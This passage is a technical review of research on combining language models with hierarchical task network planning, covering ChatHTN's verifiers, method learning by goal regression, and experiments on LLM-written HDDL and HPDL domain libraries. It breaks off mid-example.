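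Such a failure could happen in their household domain, where a robot has to clean a house and the task counts as achieved if every room is clean. Suppose a hand-written method cleans the kitchen and then the hall, but the library is missing its method for the hall, which would take the rubbish outside. ChatGPT might propose moving the rubbish from the hall into the kitchen instead. Every action is applicable and the hall ends up clean, so the verifier for the hall passes. But the kitchen is now dirty again, and only a verifier after the hand-written method for the whole house can detect that.

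The hand-written method was correct only because of an unstated assumption about how its subtasks would be done. Any library that people write for their own use probably contains many such assumptions. A designer who adds a language model to an existing HTN system therefore needs to check the existing methods as well as the model's contributions.

### Limits of the guarantee

The planner checks each task once, when its subtasks are finished. If the user's list has "clean the kitchen" followed by "clean the hall", with no task for the house above them, both verifiers pass and the plan ends with rubbish in the kitchen. The definition of soundness allows this because sometimes a later task should undo an earlier one, as when a package is sent to the customs office and then on to its destination. A user who wants both rooms clean at the end has to put the two cleaning tasks under a common task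 with its own annotation. Stating a goal separately wouldn't be enough, because Pyhop ignores goals unless the methods or operators use them.

Effects also describe only the state at the end of a task. A security patrol may finish where it started, so its effect, the guard standing at the gate, already holds before the patrol begins. An answer with no steps would then pass the verifier, unless the operators record which places the guard has visited. Hogg (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks*, acknowledges that annotated tasks can't express every HTN problem. A verifier also ignores side effects that nobody wrote down, such as other cargo travelling to the wrong city. If the operator for flying doesn't include fuel, ChatHTN will accept a flight with an empty tank.

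ChatHTN inherits SHOP's incompleteness, and its use of a language model is a second source of incompleteness. Each time ChatHTN runs out of methods, it queries the model only once. If the answer is wrong, that branch of the search fails, even though another query might have produced a correct answer. ChatHTN could therefore solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Setting the model's temperature, a parameter that controls randomness, to zero didn't prevent this.

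A failure therefore means only that ChatHTN found no plan this time. It will never return a plan for an unsolvable problem, which is an improvement over language models on their own, since they rarely recognise such problems. But the user sees the same failure whether the task is impossible or the language model happened to give an unhelpful answer.

### The tests

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN in three domains: package delivery, the household robot, and a drone that looks for disaster survivors and carries them to safety. They designed one problem for each domain so that solving it required every compound task in the domain. They used GPT-4-turbo at the default temperature of one and gave the planner up to five attempts per test. Tuning and running everything cost about $30 per domain.

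With the full library, ChatHTN solved the problem in each domain without querying ChatGPT. When the researchers removed a condition needed to solve the problem, ChatHTN returned no plan, though ChatGPT still supplied sequences of steps. The researchers then removed one method at a time, and later all the methods for one task at a time.

Removing a method sometimes made no difference and required no queries, because the method covered a special case the problem didn't need, such as a task that is already complete. Removing other methods made queries necessary, and sometimes several runs. In the paper's notation, (5, 2) means that one run failed after five queries and the next succeeded with two. When the top-level methods for moving a package were missing, ChatHTN failed repeatedly because none of the sequences ChatGPT proposed delivered the package.

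The paper also describes a "No Model" test, in which ChatHTN has no methods and ChatGPT has to plan everything. This would have measured how much the method library contributes, but the results table has no row for it.

These tests demonstrate that the program runs and that it can fill some gaps. They say little about how often it does so. With five attempts, even an unreliable planner usually earns a success. If one run works with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

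1 − (1 − p)⁵,

which is 83% for p = 0.3. One problem per domain also can't show how results vary with the problem. As for soundness, the proof carries the weight, and the unsolvable problems only test whether the code follows it.

The follow-up by Xu and Muñoz-Avila is more informative. They compared ChatHTN with a version that learns from ChatGPT's answers, again using GPT-4-turbo. They used ten random problems in each of two domains, delivery and search-and-rescue, removed one method at a time, and ran every combination three times. Each delivery problem required moving five packages around a network of three cities, and successful plans had 50 to 80 actions. Neither version solved every problem under all conditions, and both had low success rates when the highest-level method, for moving a package between cities or for the whole rescue, was missing.

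Xu and Muñoz-Avila attribute this to the length of the answer ChatGPT must then produce. In the rescue domain, it must write the whole plan, which had between 21 and 47 actions when planning succeeded. In the delivery domain, it must write one full delivery at a time, about 10 to 16 actions on average, but it may have to do so for several packages in a row. If all five packages travel between cities and each answer is right with probability q, the planner succeeds with probability about q⁵. With 90% accuracy per answer, it would solve only about 59% of such problems.

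A current model would probably do much better, given that GPT-5 has written valid plans with hundreds of steps. Letting ChatGPT reply with compound tasks as well as actions would also shorten its answers, and both papers propose this as future work. For a missing transportPackage method, the reply could then be "truck leg, plane leg, truck leg", and the method library would supply the actions. More of the plan would also come from methods that people wrote. At present ChatGPT can use any operator in the domain model, including a bicycle courier operator that no method calls.

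### Would a classical planner do the job better?

ChatHTN's prompt contains a current state, a set of operators and a list of effects to achieve, which together make up a complete classical planning problem. A conventional planner could take planeTransport's effect, at(pck, ap2), as its goal and search for actions that achieve it. Any sequence it returned would be correct, and finding a three-step sequence would take almost no time. Both ChatHTN papers cite earlier systems that called a classical planner when they found a gap in their hierarchy and then learned from the result. Neither paper tests ChatHTN against such a system.

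The comparison matters because language models are usually brought in to supply knowledge nobody has written down. In ChatHTN, people have already written down the operators and the effects, so the language model only guesses the sequence of steps. That guess could still be valuable where classical search is slow, as it may be for long plans with many objects, but the published tests don't include problems that large. For small gaps with complete operators, a classical planner looks like the better choice. The case for ChatGPT is stronger when the operators are incomplete, but ChatHTN can't help there because it rejects any step that its operators don't define.

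ChatHTN also doesn't save the decompositions it gets from the language model. After a successful query about one flight, it still has no method for the next flight, so it queries the language model again, risking another mistake. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues noticed such repeated queries in their tests and suggested storing the successful decompositions as methods.

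## Can the planner turn a model's answer into a reusable method?

ChatHTN discards each answer from the language model after using it. In November 2025, Xu and Muñoz-Avila added a learner that keeps an answer that worked and generalises it, so that the steps for rescuing one survivor become a method for rescuing others. In their tests, the planner then made fewer queries and often solved more problems. They also claim the learned methods are guaranteed to be correct. The published procedure doesn't quite guarantee this, for reasons planning researchers described in 1972, but ChatHTN's verifier tasks still protect the final plan.

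### From an answer to a method

Suppose a drone has to bring a survivor, Maria, from a location called Zulu to a safe haven, and the library has no method for rescueSurvivor(maria, zulu). The intended effect of the task is at(maria, haven). ChatGPT answers with four actions:

```
1  fly(drone1, haven, zulu)
2  pickUp(drone1, maria, zulu)
3  fly(drone1, zulu, haven)
4  drop(drone1, maria, haven)
```

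The learner creates a method only after all four actions have proved applicable and the verifier has confirmed that Maria is at the haven. It identifies the facts the actions depended on, replaces the names of particular objects with variables, and stores the result.

This differs from caching, in which a program stores an answer under the exact question and reuses it when the same question recurs. Here the question wouldn't recur, because the next task is to rescue John, and the state has changed now that Maria is at the haven.

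A method's conditions must be loose enough to fit John's case but strict enough to ensure that the steps work. Copying the whole state into the conditions would be safe but useless, because the method would apply only if Maria were back in Zulu. **Goal regression** finds the necessary facts by working backwards from the intended effect.

### Goal regression by hand

Let g be the set of facts that should hold after an action a. The facts that must hold before it are

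R(a, g) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a), provided that g ∩ del(a) = ∅.

The formula removes the facts that the action supplies from g and adds the action's preconditions. It applies only if the action deletes none of the wanted facts. For a sequence, the learner starts with the last action and works back to the first, using each result as the new g.

Suppose the drone has these operators and can carry one person at a time:

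| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly(d, x, y) | atDrone(d, x) | atDrone(d, y) | atDrone(d, x) |
| pickUp(d, p, l) | atDrone(d, l), at(p, l), empty(d) | in(p, d) | at(p, l), empty(d) |
| drop(d, p, l) | atDrone(d, l), in(p, d) | at(p, l), empty(d) | in(p, d) |

The regression starts from at(maria, haven):

| Action | Fact it supplies | What must hold before it |
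|---|---|---|
| 4, drop Maria | at(maria, haven) | atDrone(drone1, haven), in(maria, drone1) |
| 3, fly back | atDrone(drone1, haven) | atDrone(drone1, zulu), in(maria, drone1) |
| 2, pick up Maria | in(maria, drone1) | atDrone(drone1, zulu), at(maria, zulu), empty(drone1) |
| 1, fly out | atDrone(drone1, zulu) | atDrone(drone1, haven), at(maria, zulu), empty(drone1) |

The last row contains everything the sequence needs from the starting state. The weather and the other survivors have dropped out. With variables in place of the names, the method is:

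```
method rescueSurvivorLearned
  task:        rescueSurvivor(s, l)
  conditions:  atDrone(d, h), at(s, l), empty(d)
  subtasks:    fly(d, h, l), pickUp(d, s, l), fly(d, l, h), drop(d, s, h)
```

After Maria's rescue, the drone is empty and back at the haven, so the method applies to John and the planner doesn't have to query ChatGPT.

The paper's example is not quite consistent. It shows a similar four-action rescue, but the method it presents as the result has only three subtasks and requires the drone to be at the survivor's location already. That method couldn't have come from those four actions, and it wouldn't apply to John, because the drone is at the haven by then.

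### Are the learned methods correct?

Xu and Muñoz-Avila argue that a learned method achieves its task in any state that satisfies the regressed conditions. This is right for standard regression with the original names, but their printed formula leaves out two things.

One omission is that the recursion stops at the last action and returns the task's effects without regressing them through that action. In the example, nothing would then count as the source of at(maria, haven), so the method would require the survivor to be at the haven and in Zulu at the same time. It could apply only if those were the same place. The learner did reduce the number of queries in the experiments, so the program presumably handles the last action correctly.

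The formula also lacks the condition about deleted facts. This does no harm as long as the names stay in place, because the learner only regresses sequences that have just worked. If an action had deleted a fact that was still needed, a later action or the verifier would have failed.

Variables change this. Suppose the planner has no method for checkSurvivors(zulu), the task of getting everyone out of Zulu, where Maria and John are. ChatGPT answers with two round trips, and the learned conditions include at(s1, l) and at(s2, l), one for each survivor. Only Ana is at the next location, but the conditions still hold because the planner can let both s1 and s2 stand for her. The drone takes Ana to the haven, flies back and has nobody to pick up. The second pick-up needs the fact that Ana is at the location, which the first pick-up deleted. The method worked for Maria and John because picking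 up one didn't change the other's location.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson ran into this problem in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972) when they generalised plans for a mobile robot. One plan pushed two boxes to two locations. Once they replaced the boxes with variables, the planner could use one box for both variables and infer that it was in two places at once. They fixed this by comparing each action's deletions with the facts in the generalised plan and, wherever two variables could clash, requiring them to stand for different objects. Adding s1 ≠ s2 would fix the drone's method in the same way, but the 2025 procedure doesn't add such conditions.

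Fikes and colleagues had two other objections to replacing every name with a variable. One is that an operator may work only for a particular object, in which case the object's name has to stay. Xu and Muñoz-Avila allow for this by assuming that no operator mentions a particular object, and they note that the procedure would have to change if one did.

The other objection is that a method can be too narrow. In the learned rescue, h is both where the drone starts and where it takes the survivor, only because these were the same place in Maria's case. A drone starting from a third location could use the same kinds of steps, but the method doesn't cover it. The 1972 procedure gives each occurrence of a name its own variable and merges variables when the actions' preconditions require it. Mooney and Bennett compare this with two later procedures in *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*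 (1986). One of these regresses from a general goal and then makes a forward pass to generalise the rest of the plan. They conclude that all three procedures produce the same result, so any of them would separate the drone's starting point from its destination.

Regression may also drop the requirement that the haven, h, be safe. The annotation for rescueSurvivor includes this requirement in its preconditions, but regression starts from the effects. If no operator requires a safe haven, the condition is lost, and h can be any place where the drone happens to be. A drone parked in another danger zone could then collect Maria and bring her there. Hogg's definition of annotated tasks would prevent this by requiring every object in an effect to be a parameter of the task, which would fix the haven in advance. The method printed in the 2025 paper does require the haven to be safe, so the program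 may have its own way of keeping the condition.

ChatHTN also puts a verifier after learned methods, so these errors cause wasted search or an extra query rather than a wrong plan, provided the verifier tests for the right haven. The claim that learning preserves soundness is therefore better supported than the claim that the learned methods are correct. If someone copied the learned library into an ordinary HTN planner, which has no verifiers, the same errors could produce wrong plans.

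### Stopping when the work is done

Xu and Muñoz-Avila also give the planner a **termination method** for each annotated task. Its conditions are the task's intended effects, and its only subtask is an action called doNothing, which has no preconditions and changes nothing. For truckTransport(p, s, d), the condition is at(p, d), so if the package is already at its destination, the planner moves on without a query. The learner doesn't have to discover these methods, because the annotation already contains all the information needed to build them.

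They also end repetition. The hand-written method for checkSurvivors(l) rescues one survivor and then calls checkSurvivors(l) again, until nobody is left and the termination method applies.

This convenience becomes a fault when a task's stated effect already holds at the start, as it does for the security patrol. The termination method then lets the planner count the patrol as done before the guard has moved, without ChatGPT returning even an empty answer.

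### What the learner changed in the tests

In their GPT-4-turbo tests, Xu and Muñoz-Avila ran ChatHTN 30 times with the learner and 30 times without it for each method they removed. They erased all learned methods after every problem, so the learner could help only when a task recurred within the same problem, as in a problem with five survivors to rescue.

The version with the learner consistently made fewer queries than the version without it. It also solved at least as many problems, and in some conditions more.

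Learning doesn't make ChatGPT's answers any better. It improves the success rate by reducing the number of times that the planner depends on one. Five deliveries between cities involve up to ten truck legs. If the truck method is missing and each new answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten independent answers are all right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

A planner that could reuse correct answers would need fewer of them, but still more than one, because on some legs the truck may first have to drive to the package, and one learned method won't fit every case. The advantage over ChatHTN is also limited because ChatHTN can sometimes recover from a wrong answer by backtracking.

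This benefit would shrink with a more accurate model. If each answer had a 99.5% chance of being right, ten answers would all be right about 95% of the time even without learning. Learning would still save time, since each query takes seconds.

Success rates stayed low, with or without the learner, when the highest-level method was missing. A method learned at that level has few chances to be reused. In the rescue domain, the whole problem is one task, so once ChatGPT's plan succeeds, no task is left that could reuse the method. In the delivery domain, a method learned from the first package could help with the second only if the vehicles are in matching positions. After the first delivery, the plane is in another city, and the next package may need an extra flight that the stored sequence doesn't include.

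Erasing the methods kept the comparison clean, but the comparison therefore did not show how a library would develop over hundreds of problems. The library might cover more and more cases or fill up with narrow methods that the planner has to try and reject.

### Two survivors, but not three

The 2025 learner stores every method as a fixed list of actions, whereas the hand-written checkSurvivors works for any number of people because it calls itself. At a location with two survivors, the learner stores a method with exactly two rescues. If a location has three, that method leaves one behind, and the planner has to query ChatGPT for a longer sequence, which becomes another method. This repeats for each new number of survivors, and the longer the sequence, the more opportunities ChatGPT has to make a mistake.

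Xu and Muñoz-Avila suggest either letting ChatGPT answer with compound tasks or looking for repeated patterns in its action sequences. HTN-MAKER, the earlier program that learns from example plans, does something close to the second. According to Hogg, it examines every unbroken stretch of a plan, taking shorter stretches before the longer ones that contain them, and looks for annotated tasks that each stretch accomplishes. It can then use those tasks as subtasks in the methods for longer stretches. In the rescue of Maria and John, it could find that the first four actions accomplish rescueSurvivor and that the remaining four accomplish checkSurvivors by leaving Zulu empty. Together, these tasks give the recursive method "rescue one survivor, then check again".

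However, recursion weakens the guarantee. Regression can trace all the consequences of a fixed list of actions. But a compound subtask can be done in several ways, and its annotation lists only the effects they all share. Hogg points out that each way may have its own side effects. A learned method with compound subtasks can therefore fail because of another method in the library. A hand-written cleaning method fails in a similar way when someone moves the rubbish into a room that is already clean.

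### Practising on small problems first

The next version of the planner, ChatHTN+, accepts both compound tasks and actions in the language model's answers. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) gave it a much harder test in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, where it started with operators and annotated tasks but no methods, and kept what it learned.

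Learning while solving large problems was unreliable because the model occasionally proposed steps that achieved the current task but made a later one impossible. The planner couldn't identify which step had caused the failure, so it backtracked one decision at a time and queried the model again along the way. The researchers capped prompts at 30, and the planner reached the cap without finding a solution on medium and large problems in two of the four domains.

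Their remedy was to let the planner practise. A language model first solves a small random problem and marks which actions accomplish which compound tasks. A program runs the actions to check that they work and achieve the main task. It then cuts the solution into exercises. A delivery with three actions per leg gives four of them:

| Exercise | Starting state |
|---|---|
| Truck leg to the airport | Start of the problem |
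| Flight | After action 3 |
| Truck leg to the destination | After action 6 |
| Whole delivery | Start of the problem |

By the time the planner reaches the whole delivery, it already has methods for the legs. (The paper's pseudocode pairs each leg with the state after it, when there would be nothing left to do, but its worked example uses the states shown here.)

Without practice, the planner failed in two domains, Mystery and Factory, the latter from a planning competition. Mystery is the delivery domain with its vocabulary replaced, and its test problems contain the same average number of facts as the delivery problems, up to 1,606. The planner solved the delivery problems without practice but not the larger Mystery problems, so it must have benefited from familiar words such as "truck". The paper doesn't name the language model. A model that copes well with renaming, as Gemini 3.1 Pro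 does in classical planning, might need the exercises less.

After practising on problems averaging 54 facts, the planner applied the methods it had learned to Factory problems averaging 2,082. This suggests that the methods generalise to much larger problems, though the paper reports costs and not success rates. The paper also doesn't include the learned methods, so it is unclear whether any are recursive.

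In their abstract, Xu and Muñoz-Avila claim that practising beforehand uses substantially fewer tokens than learning while solving problems, but their results are more mixed. In the two simpler domains, the practised planner used more tokens in total because the exercises themselves used many. In Factory and Mystery, it used a similar number or fewer on the small test problems. The unpractised planner produced no solutions to the larger ones, so token use could not be compared. The planner did best with exercises chosen by a human expert, after which it needed no queries during the tests. Xu and Muñoz-Avila say that choosing those exercises took considerable effort and expertise.

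The learner needs only a working sequence of actions, which can come from any source. A classical planner could solve the small problems using the same operators, and HTN-MAKER could search through stretches of the plan to identify the tasks that the actions accomplish. Xu and Muñoz-Avila cite an earlier system that built its exercises by analysing the planning problems symbolically, without a language model, but they don't compare their results with it.

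## Can a language model write a whole method library?

Xu and Muñoz-Avila's learner adds one method at a time, and only after its steps have worked. A language model could instead write the entire library from a description of the domain before planning starts. In a large 2025 test, this almost never succeeded. Out of 2,270 attempts, 30 produced a hierarchical model that a planner could load, and 17 of those led to a plan. Newer language models do much better when given the operators and shown their syntax errors, but their libraries often still can't accomplish the task.

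### From a description to an HDDL file

Puerta-Merino and colleagues ran that test with L2HP, their software toolkit for getting planning models out of language models. It extends an earlier toolkit, L2P, which handles only PDDL. The route from text to plan has four steps:

1. A program puts the description of the problem into a prompt template and asks for an answer in Markdown, a simple way of formatting text with headings and lists.
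2. The language model fills in the template.
3. A parser reads the headings and lists and turns them into data structures for types, predicates, actions, tasks and methods. The program then writes these out as an HDDL domain file and an HDDL problem file.
4. Aries, a planner that accepts HDDL, searches for a plan.

For the package delivery, part of the answer in step 2 might look like this:

```
### truckTransportM
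Task: truckTransport
Parameters:
- ?p - package
- ?s - place
- ?d - place
- ?t - truck
Subtasks:
- loadTruck ?t ?p ?s
- drive ?t ?s ?d
- unloadTruck ?t ?p ?d
```

The team chose Markdown because language models are trained on a great deal of it and produce it more reliably than HDDL. Markdown also lets the model reason in ordinary sentences before it writes a definition. The drawback is that it adds a second format the model can get wrong, since the parser can read only a fixed layout.

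Puerta-Merino and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds, with examples from Blocksworld:

| Failure | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | The model describes a parameter as "a table called ?t" instead of listing its name and type | The parser |
| Syntax error | The model uses "block" both as an object and as a type | The planner, when it loads the files |
| No plan found | The action for stacking lacks the effect that one block is now on the other | The search, which fails |
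| Wrong plan found | The method for moving a block to the table leaves out the step of unstacking it | Nothing in the pipeline |

The last example is the same mistake as a truckTransportM without unloadTruck, and the planner reports success. The problems came with reference plans, but comparing against those doesn't reliably show whether a model is correct either, because a correct model can produce a different plan and a wrong one can produce the same plan by coincidence. The team therefore counted only the failures the software could detect, so the 17 successes are models that produced a plan but may not describe the right problem.

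### 2,270 problems, twice

The descriptions came from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems in ordinary English that spell out every action and its restrictions. For each problem, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to write a complete model, once in PDDL and once in HDDL. In the table, "loaded" means the planner accepted the syntax.

| Domain | Problems | Parsed, PDDL | Parsed, HDDL | Loaded, PDDL | Loaded, HDDL | Solved, PDDL | Solved, HDDL |
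|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 99 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Mystery | 600 | 169 | 423 | 121 | 16 | 98 | 10 |
| Depots | 500 | 237 | 343 | 78 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| Logistics | 285 | 173 | 29 | 102 | 1 | 85 | 0 |
| OD_Logistics | 285 | 79 | 108 | 68 | 7 | 66 | 3 |
| **Total** | **2,270** | **757** | **903** | **461** | **30** | **401** | **17** |

The parser accepted 40% of the HDDL answers and 33% of the PDDL answers. The planner then loaded only 3.3% of the parsed HDDL models, compared with 61% of the parsed PDDL models.

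An HDDL model contains more than a PDDL model, so it offers more chances for a mistake, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose that a model loads only if every detail in it is right, and that the details are equally reliable in both languages. For the loading rate to fall from 61% to 3.3%, the hierarchical models would need k times as many details, where

0.61ᵏ = 0.033, so k ≈ 7.

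The team reports that the hierarchies were often shallow or flat, which makes a factor of seven hard to believe. Either Gemini wrote tasks and methods much less reliably than actions, or a recurring incompatibility between the template and the planner made nearly every file fail.

The table gives some reason to suspect repeated clashes. None of the 600 Blocksworld answers in HDDL got through the parser, while 423 of the 600 Mystery answers (71%) did. In PlanBench, Mystery is Blocksworld with its vocabulary replaced, so the two need much the same methods, and difficulty with planning would not explain why only the familiar version failed every time. Something in the ordinary wording probably led Gemini to include in every answer a phrase the parser couldn't read, perhaps one like "a table called ?t". If so, a small change to the template might have got hundreds more answers through the parser,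 though few of them might have loaded afterwards.

The 2,270 problems also cover only five domains, two of which are disguised versions of others. Gemini rewrote the domain from scratch for every problem, so the test repeats the same five cases many times.

### What the test left out

PlanBench was built for classical planning. Its descriptions list actions but no compound tasks or methods, so Gemini had to invent the hierarchy. In PDDL mode, it only had to translate the descriptions. Puerta-Merino and colleagues think this difference probably explains the gap, and they call for new datasets that describe hierarchies in words. Until such a dataset exists, the comparison between 1% and 20% reflects both how well a model writes HDDL and how well it invents a hierarchy.

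The experiment was also a simple baseline. It used one template for each language, left out the solved example that PlanBench supplies with each problem, and did not let the model correct a file after an error message, although L2P already supported this. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was not strong even in late 2025.

A further complication is that PlanBench states goals as conditions, such as "the red block is on the blue block", which the model has to turn into a list of tasks. Schwaab and Pereira (2025), in *Tradução Automatizada de PDDL para planejamento em HTN*, tested this conversion separately. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite a PDDL problem, the PDDL domain and a finished HDDL domain, methods included. The language model had to write the HDDL problem file or, in an easier version, only its initial task network. The planner PANDA then tried to solve the result.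 There were ten problems in each of six domains, with three runs per prompt. Averaged over the domains, PANDA solved these shares:

| What the model had to write | Example in the prompt | Flash | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem file | None | 18% | 0% |
| Whole problem file | Another HDDL problem | 73% | 41% |
| Whole problem file | A problem in both languages | 75% | 44% |
| Initial task network only | None | 63% | 58% |
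| Initial task network only | Another HDDL problem | 68% | 48% |
| Initial task network only | A problem in both languages | 72% | 48% |

A single example of the format raised Flash from 18% to 73%, so most of its failures without one must have come from unfamiliarity with HDDL rather than from the planning. L2HP's result therefore looks more like the effect of asking for a rare language with little help than a limit of language models.

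Some failures persisted with every prompt. Flash never solved more than 37% of problems in Depots, and Flash-Lite never solved more than 20% in Blocksworld. Schwaab and Pereira trace these failures to the order of the initial tasks. A PDDL goal is an unordered set of conditions, but the initial tasks here had a fixed order. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, the task of putting B on C must come first. If the task of putting A on B comes first, the planner must later take A off to move B, and no remaining task puts A back.

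### Starting from the operators and a video

If a PDDL domain already exists, the language model can keep its actions and add only the hierarchy. La, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models*, built a pipeline for this called Vision2HTN. It takes a PDDL domain and frames from a video of someone performing the task, and produces an HDDL domain with new tasks and methods. Two parsers check the syntax, and if they find errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrects the file using the error messages.

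The team compared three models that were current in April 2026, GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested them on Blocksworld and Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver soup. They varied the demonstrations, from none to long and complicated ones, and whether the prompt included a list of compound tasks. This gave 144 libraries for each domain. They then wrote test problems by hand at three levels of difficulty and gave PANDA 60 seconds to solve each one.

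Syntax was now rarely an obstacle. The comparisons of success rates include all 144 Blocksworld libraries and 141 of the 144 for Overcooked. La and colleagues found that the repair step mostly fixed typos and other small errors and left the structure of the tasks and methods alone. Blocksworld was the easier domain, with high success rates throughout, although L2HP had failed there in all 600 attempts. The operators, the repair loop and the language models all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The training data may also have helped, since it probably includes Blocksworld models in both PDDL and HDDL.

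Researchers disagree about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples. Sinha (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for HTN Domain Model Generation via Prompt Engineering*, recommends it for teaching models the syntax of a rare planning language. Puerta-Merino and colleagues advise against it, because it needs large datasets and a better general model may soon make the fine-tuned model obsolete. On syntax, at least, the 2026 results support Puerta-Merino and colleagues.

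Overcooked was much harder. Of the libraries for that game, 63 solved no problem at any level. The team inspected those 63 and found that 30 had at least one action that no method used, like the bicycle courier. The action most often missing was putting an item down on a table, which the cooks need to do to pass things to each other. A few libraries left out cooking. Adding missing actions to a finished library is a separate research problem. *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars* (Lutalo and Bercher, 2026) approaches it by starting from a plan that the repaired library has to allow.

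The other 33 libraries used every action but solved no problems. Their methods might have had wrong conditions or steps in the wrong order, or the search might have run out of time.

Including a list of compound tasks in the prompt clearly raised success on the basic and intermediate problems in Overcooked, but made little difference in Blocksworld. So in an unfamiliar domain, part of the difficulty is deciding what the compound tasks should be before writing methods for them. People can write that list with much less work than a full library, and anyone who writes annotated tasks for a planner like ChatHTN already has it.

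The evidence that the videos helped is weaker. In Blocksworld, libraries written without any demonstration did slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Overcooked, libraries based on no video, or on a video of two cooks working separately, solved none of the hard problems, while some based on videos with cooperation solved a few. This is what one would expect if the models had learned to cooperate from the demonstration. The team found six significant differences, but if they compared every pair of video settings on all five of their measures in both games, they ran 60 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. There were also only three Overcooked videos, each cut from a 60-second recording because longer ones didn't fit into the models' input.

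More methods did not mean a better library. Claude wrote the most methods for Blocksworld and did well there. Gemini wrote the fewest for both Blocksworld and Overcooked, yet it beat GPT 5.4 in Blocksworld and did best of the three models in Overcooked.

### Old models and manuals as sources

People who need a library have often written something similar before. *Enhancing HTN planning with large language models and case-based retrieval* (2025), a thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes a system that draws on earlier models. A language model extracts the main elements from a free-form task description, and the system searches its memory for a similar case. It then reuses or adapts the stored model, or generates a new one if nothing fits. The system writes the result as files in HPDL, a less common relative of HDDL, and validates them before passing them to a planner called SH.

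The system produced plans for over 87% of the 425 evaluation tasks, which spanned more than 130 domains. It also outperformed a language model that wrote the files directly. The 87% is not directly comparable with L2HP's 0.75% because it covers both retrieved and newly generated models. With about three tasks per domain, the system can often reuse a stored model, and in those cases the language model doesn't write a library. The result is good evidence that retrieval makes a practical system more reliable, which will matter more to many users than who wrote the methods. Judging whether language models can write libraries would require the success rate for new domains alone.

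Manuals are another possible source, since many organisations have written down their procedures as checklists or operating instructions. In a 2025 workshop paper subtitled "A Proposal", Fine-Morris and colleagues suggested that a language model could turn such documents into hierarchical planning models. La and colleagues credit them with showing that prompts based on documents can produce plausible HDDL. That is a low standard, because a library that omits the cooking step can also look plausible. The idea is still attractive, because a manual's chapters, procedures and numbered steps usually provide the hierarchy that PlanBench lacks.

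### One pass or several

Sinha had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write HPDL models for four domains and got similar results whether the model wrote the whole domain at once or in pieces. In the gradual version, the model wrote one action, received it as part of the next prompt, wrote the second, and continued through all the actions and then all the tasks. Working in pieces seems natural for a long file with many parts that depend on each other, and Sinha had expected it to do clearly better.

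Jacopin and Takahashi (2026), in *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, had more success by dividing the work differently. Their system, htn-creator, produces libraries for agents that act through software. It takes a collection of servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to programs. Its output includes actions, methods, starting states and a layer that **binds** each action to a tool, so that a step in the plan can trigger a call to a program.

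Binding brings in a problem that HDDL files don't have. Suppose one tool books a truck and returns its number, and the next tool needs that number to request a pick-up. The number doesn't exist when the language model writes the library, so the model has to write a placeholder, which the system fills in when the plan runs. In the Python code the placeholder looks like ordinary text. Jacopin and Takahashi found that a model working in a single prompt confuses this flow of data with the structure of the tasks. They therefore split the work into three passes:

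| Pass | What the model settles | In the truck example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which actions, tasks and methods exist | Book a truck, then request a pick-up |
| Data flow | Which results go into which later steps | The truck's number goes from the booking to the pick-up |
| Binding | Which tool carries out each action | The booking tool and the dispatch tool |

The system validates each pass before the next one begins, which may be why it succeeded where Sinha's version gained nothing. Sinha had no automatic syntax checker for HPDL, so a mistake in an early action could carry over into every later prompt. Sinha also divided a single job into parts of the same kind, whereas the three passes separate concerns that a model tends to mix up.

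The test used one case, a laboratory robot setting called "bio-robot", with two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, and three runs per configuration. With the second version of the instructions, both models' output passed all the quality checks. Without instructions, it passed about 48%. Haiku, the smaller model, matched Sonnet in quality but followed the sequence of passes less consistently. The runs with instructions also used fewer tokens. Three runs per configuration on one case show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how often it would. If Jacopin and Takahashi revised their instructions after seeing the first version fail on the same case, the perfect score also overstates how well the second version works.

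### Actions come out better than methods

Sinha's experiment best shows which parts of a library go wrong, because Sinha counted the corrections each model needed. The prompts explained HPDL, showed a sample and described the domain. Without the sample, the output had so many errors that Sinha gave up counting them. The table shows the average number of corrections for GPT-4o with a technical description of the domain. GPT-4's numbers were similar.

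| Domain | Actions, predicates and parameters | Methods | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: swap two objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Satellite: take images from space | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Cafeteria: control the lighting | 0 | 45 | 25 |

The actions were almost perfect in every domain, except that some cafeteria actions lacked the entry for their preconditions, which Sinha counted under syntax. The methods got worse as the hierarchy became deeper. The counts are totals, and a larger file has more places for errors, so the size of the cafeteria model explains part of the jump in the last row. But the actions in that file didn't get worse in the same way.

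A likely reason is that an action is self-contained. The definition of loadTruck depends only on what loading does, while the method for a truck leg depends on when it should apply, what each subtask requires and what the other methods for the same task already cover. In the satellite domain, the steps inside the methods were in the right order, and most of the errors were in the preconditions, which determine when a method applies. In the cafeteria, the order of the steps was often wrong too, especially where several tasks had similar names and meanings.

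GPT-4 and GPT-4o kept using "exists", a keyword from PDDL that HPDL lacks, in method preconditions, even after Sinha had removed it from the prompts. A parser that returns error messages would catch this mistake immediately, and evidence from Vision2HTN suggests that a current model would then correct it.

Another mistake concerned recursion. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it, and the task of clearing a block has to deal with whatever is on top first:

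```
method clearBlockM
  task:        clearBlock(x)
  conditions:  on(y, x)
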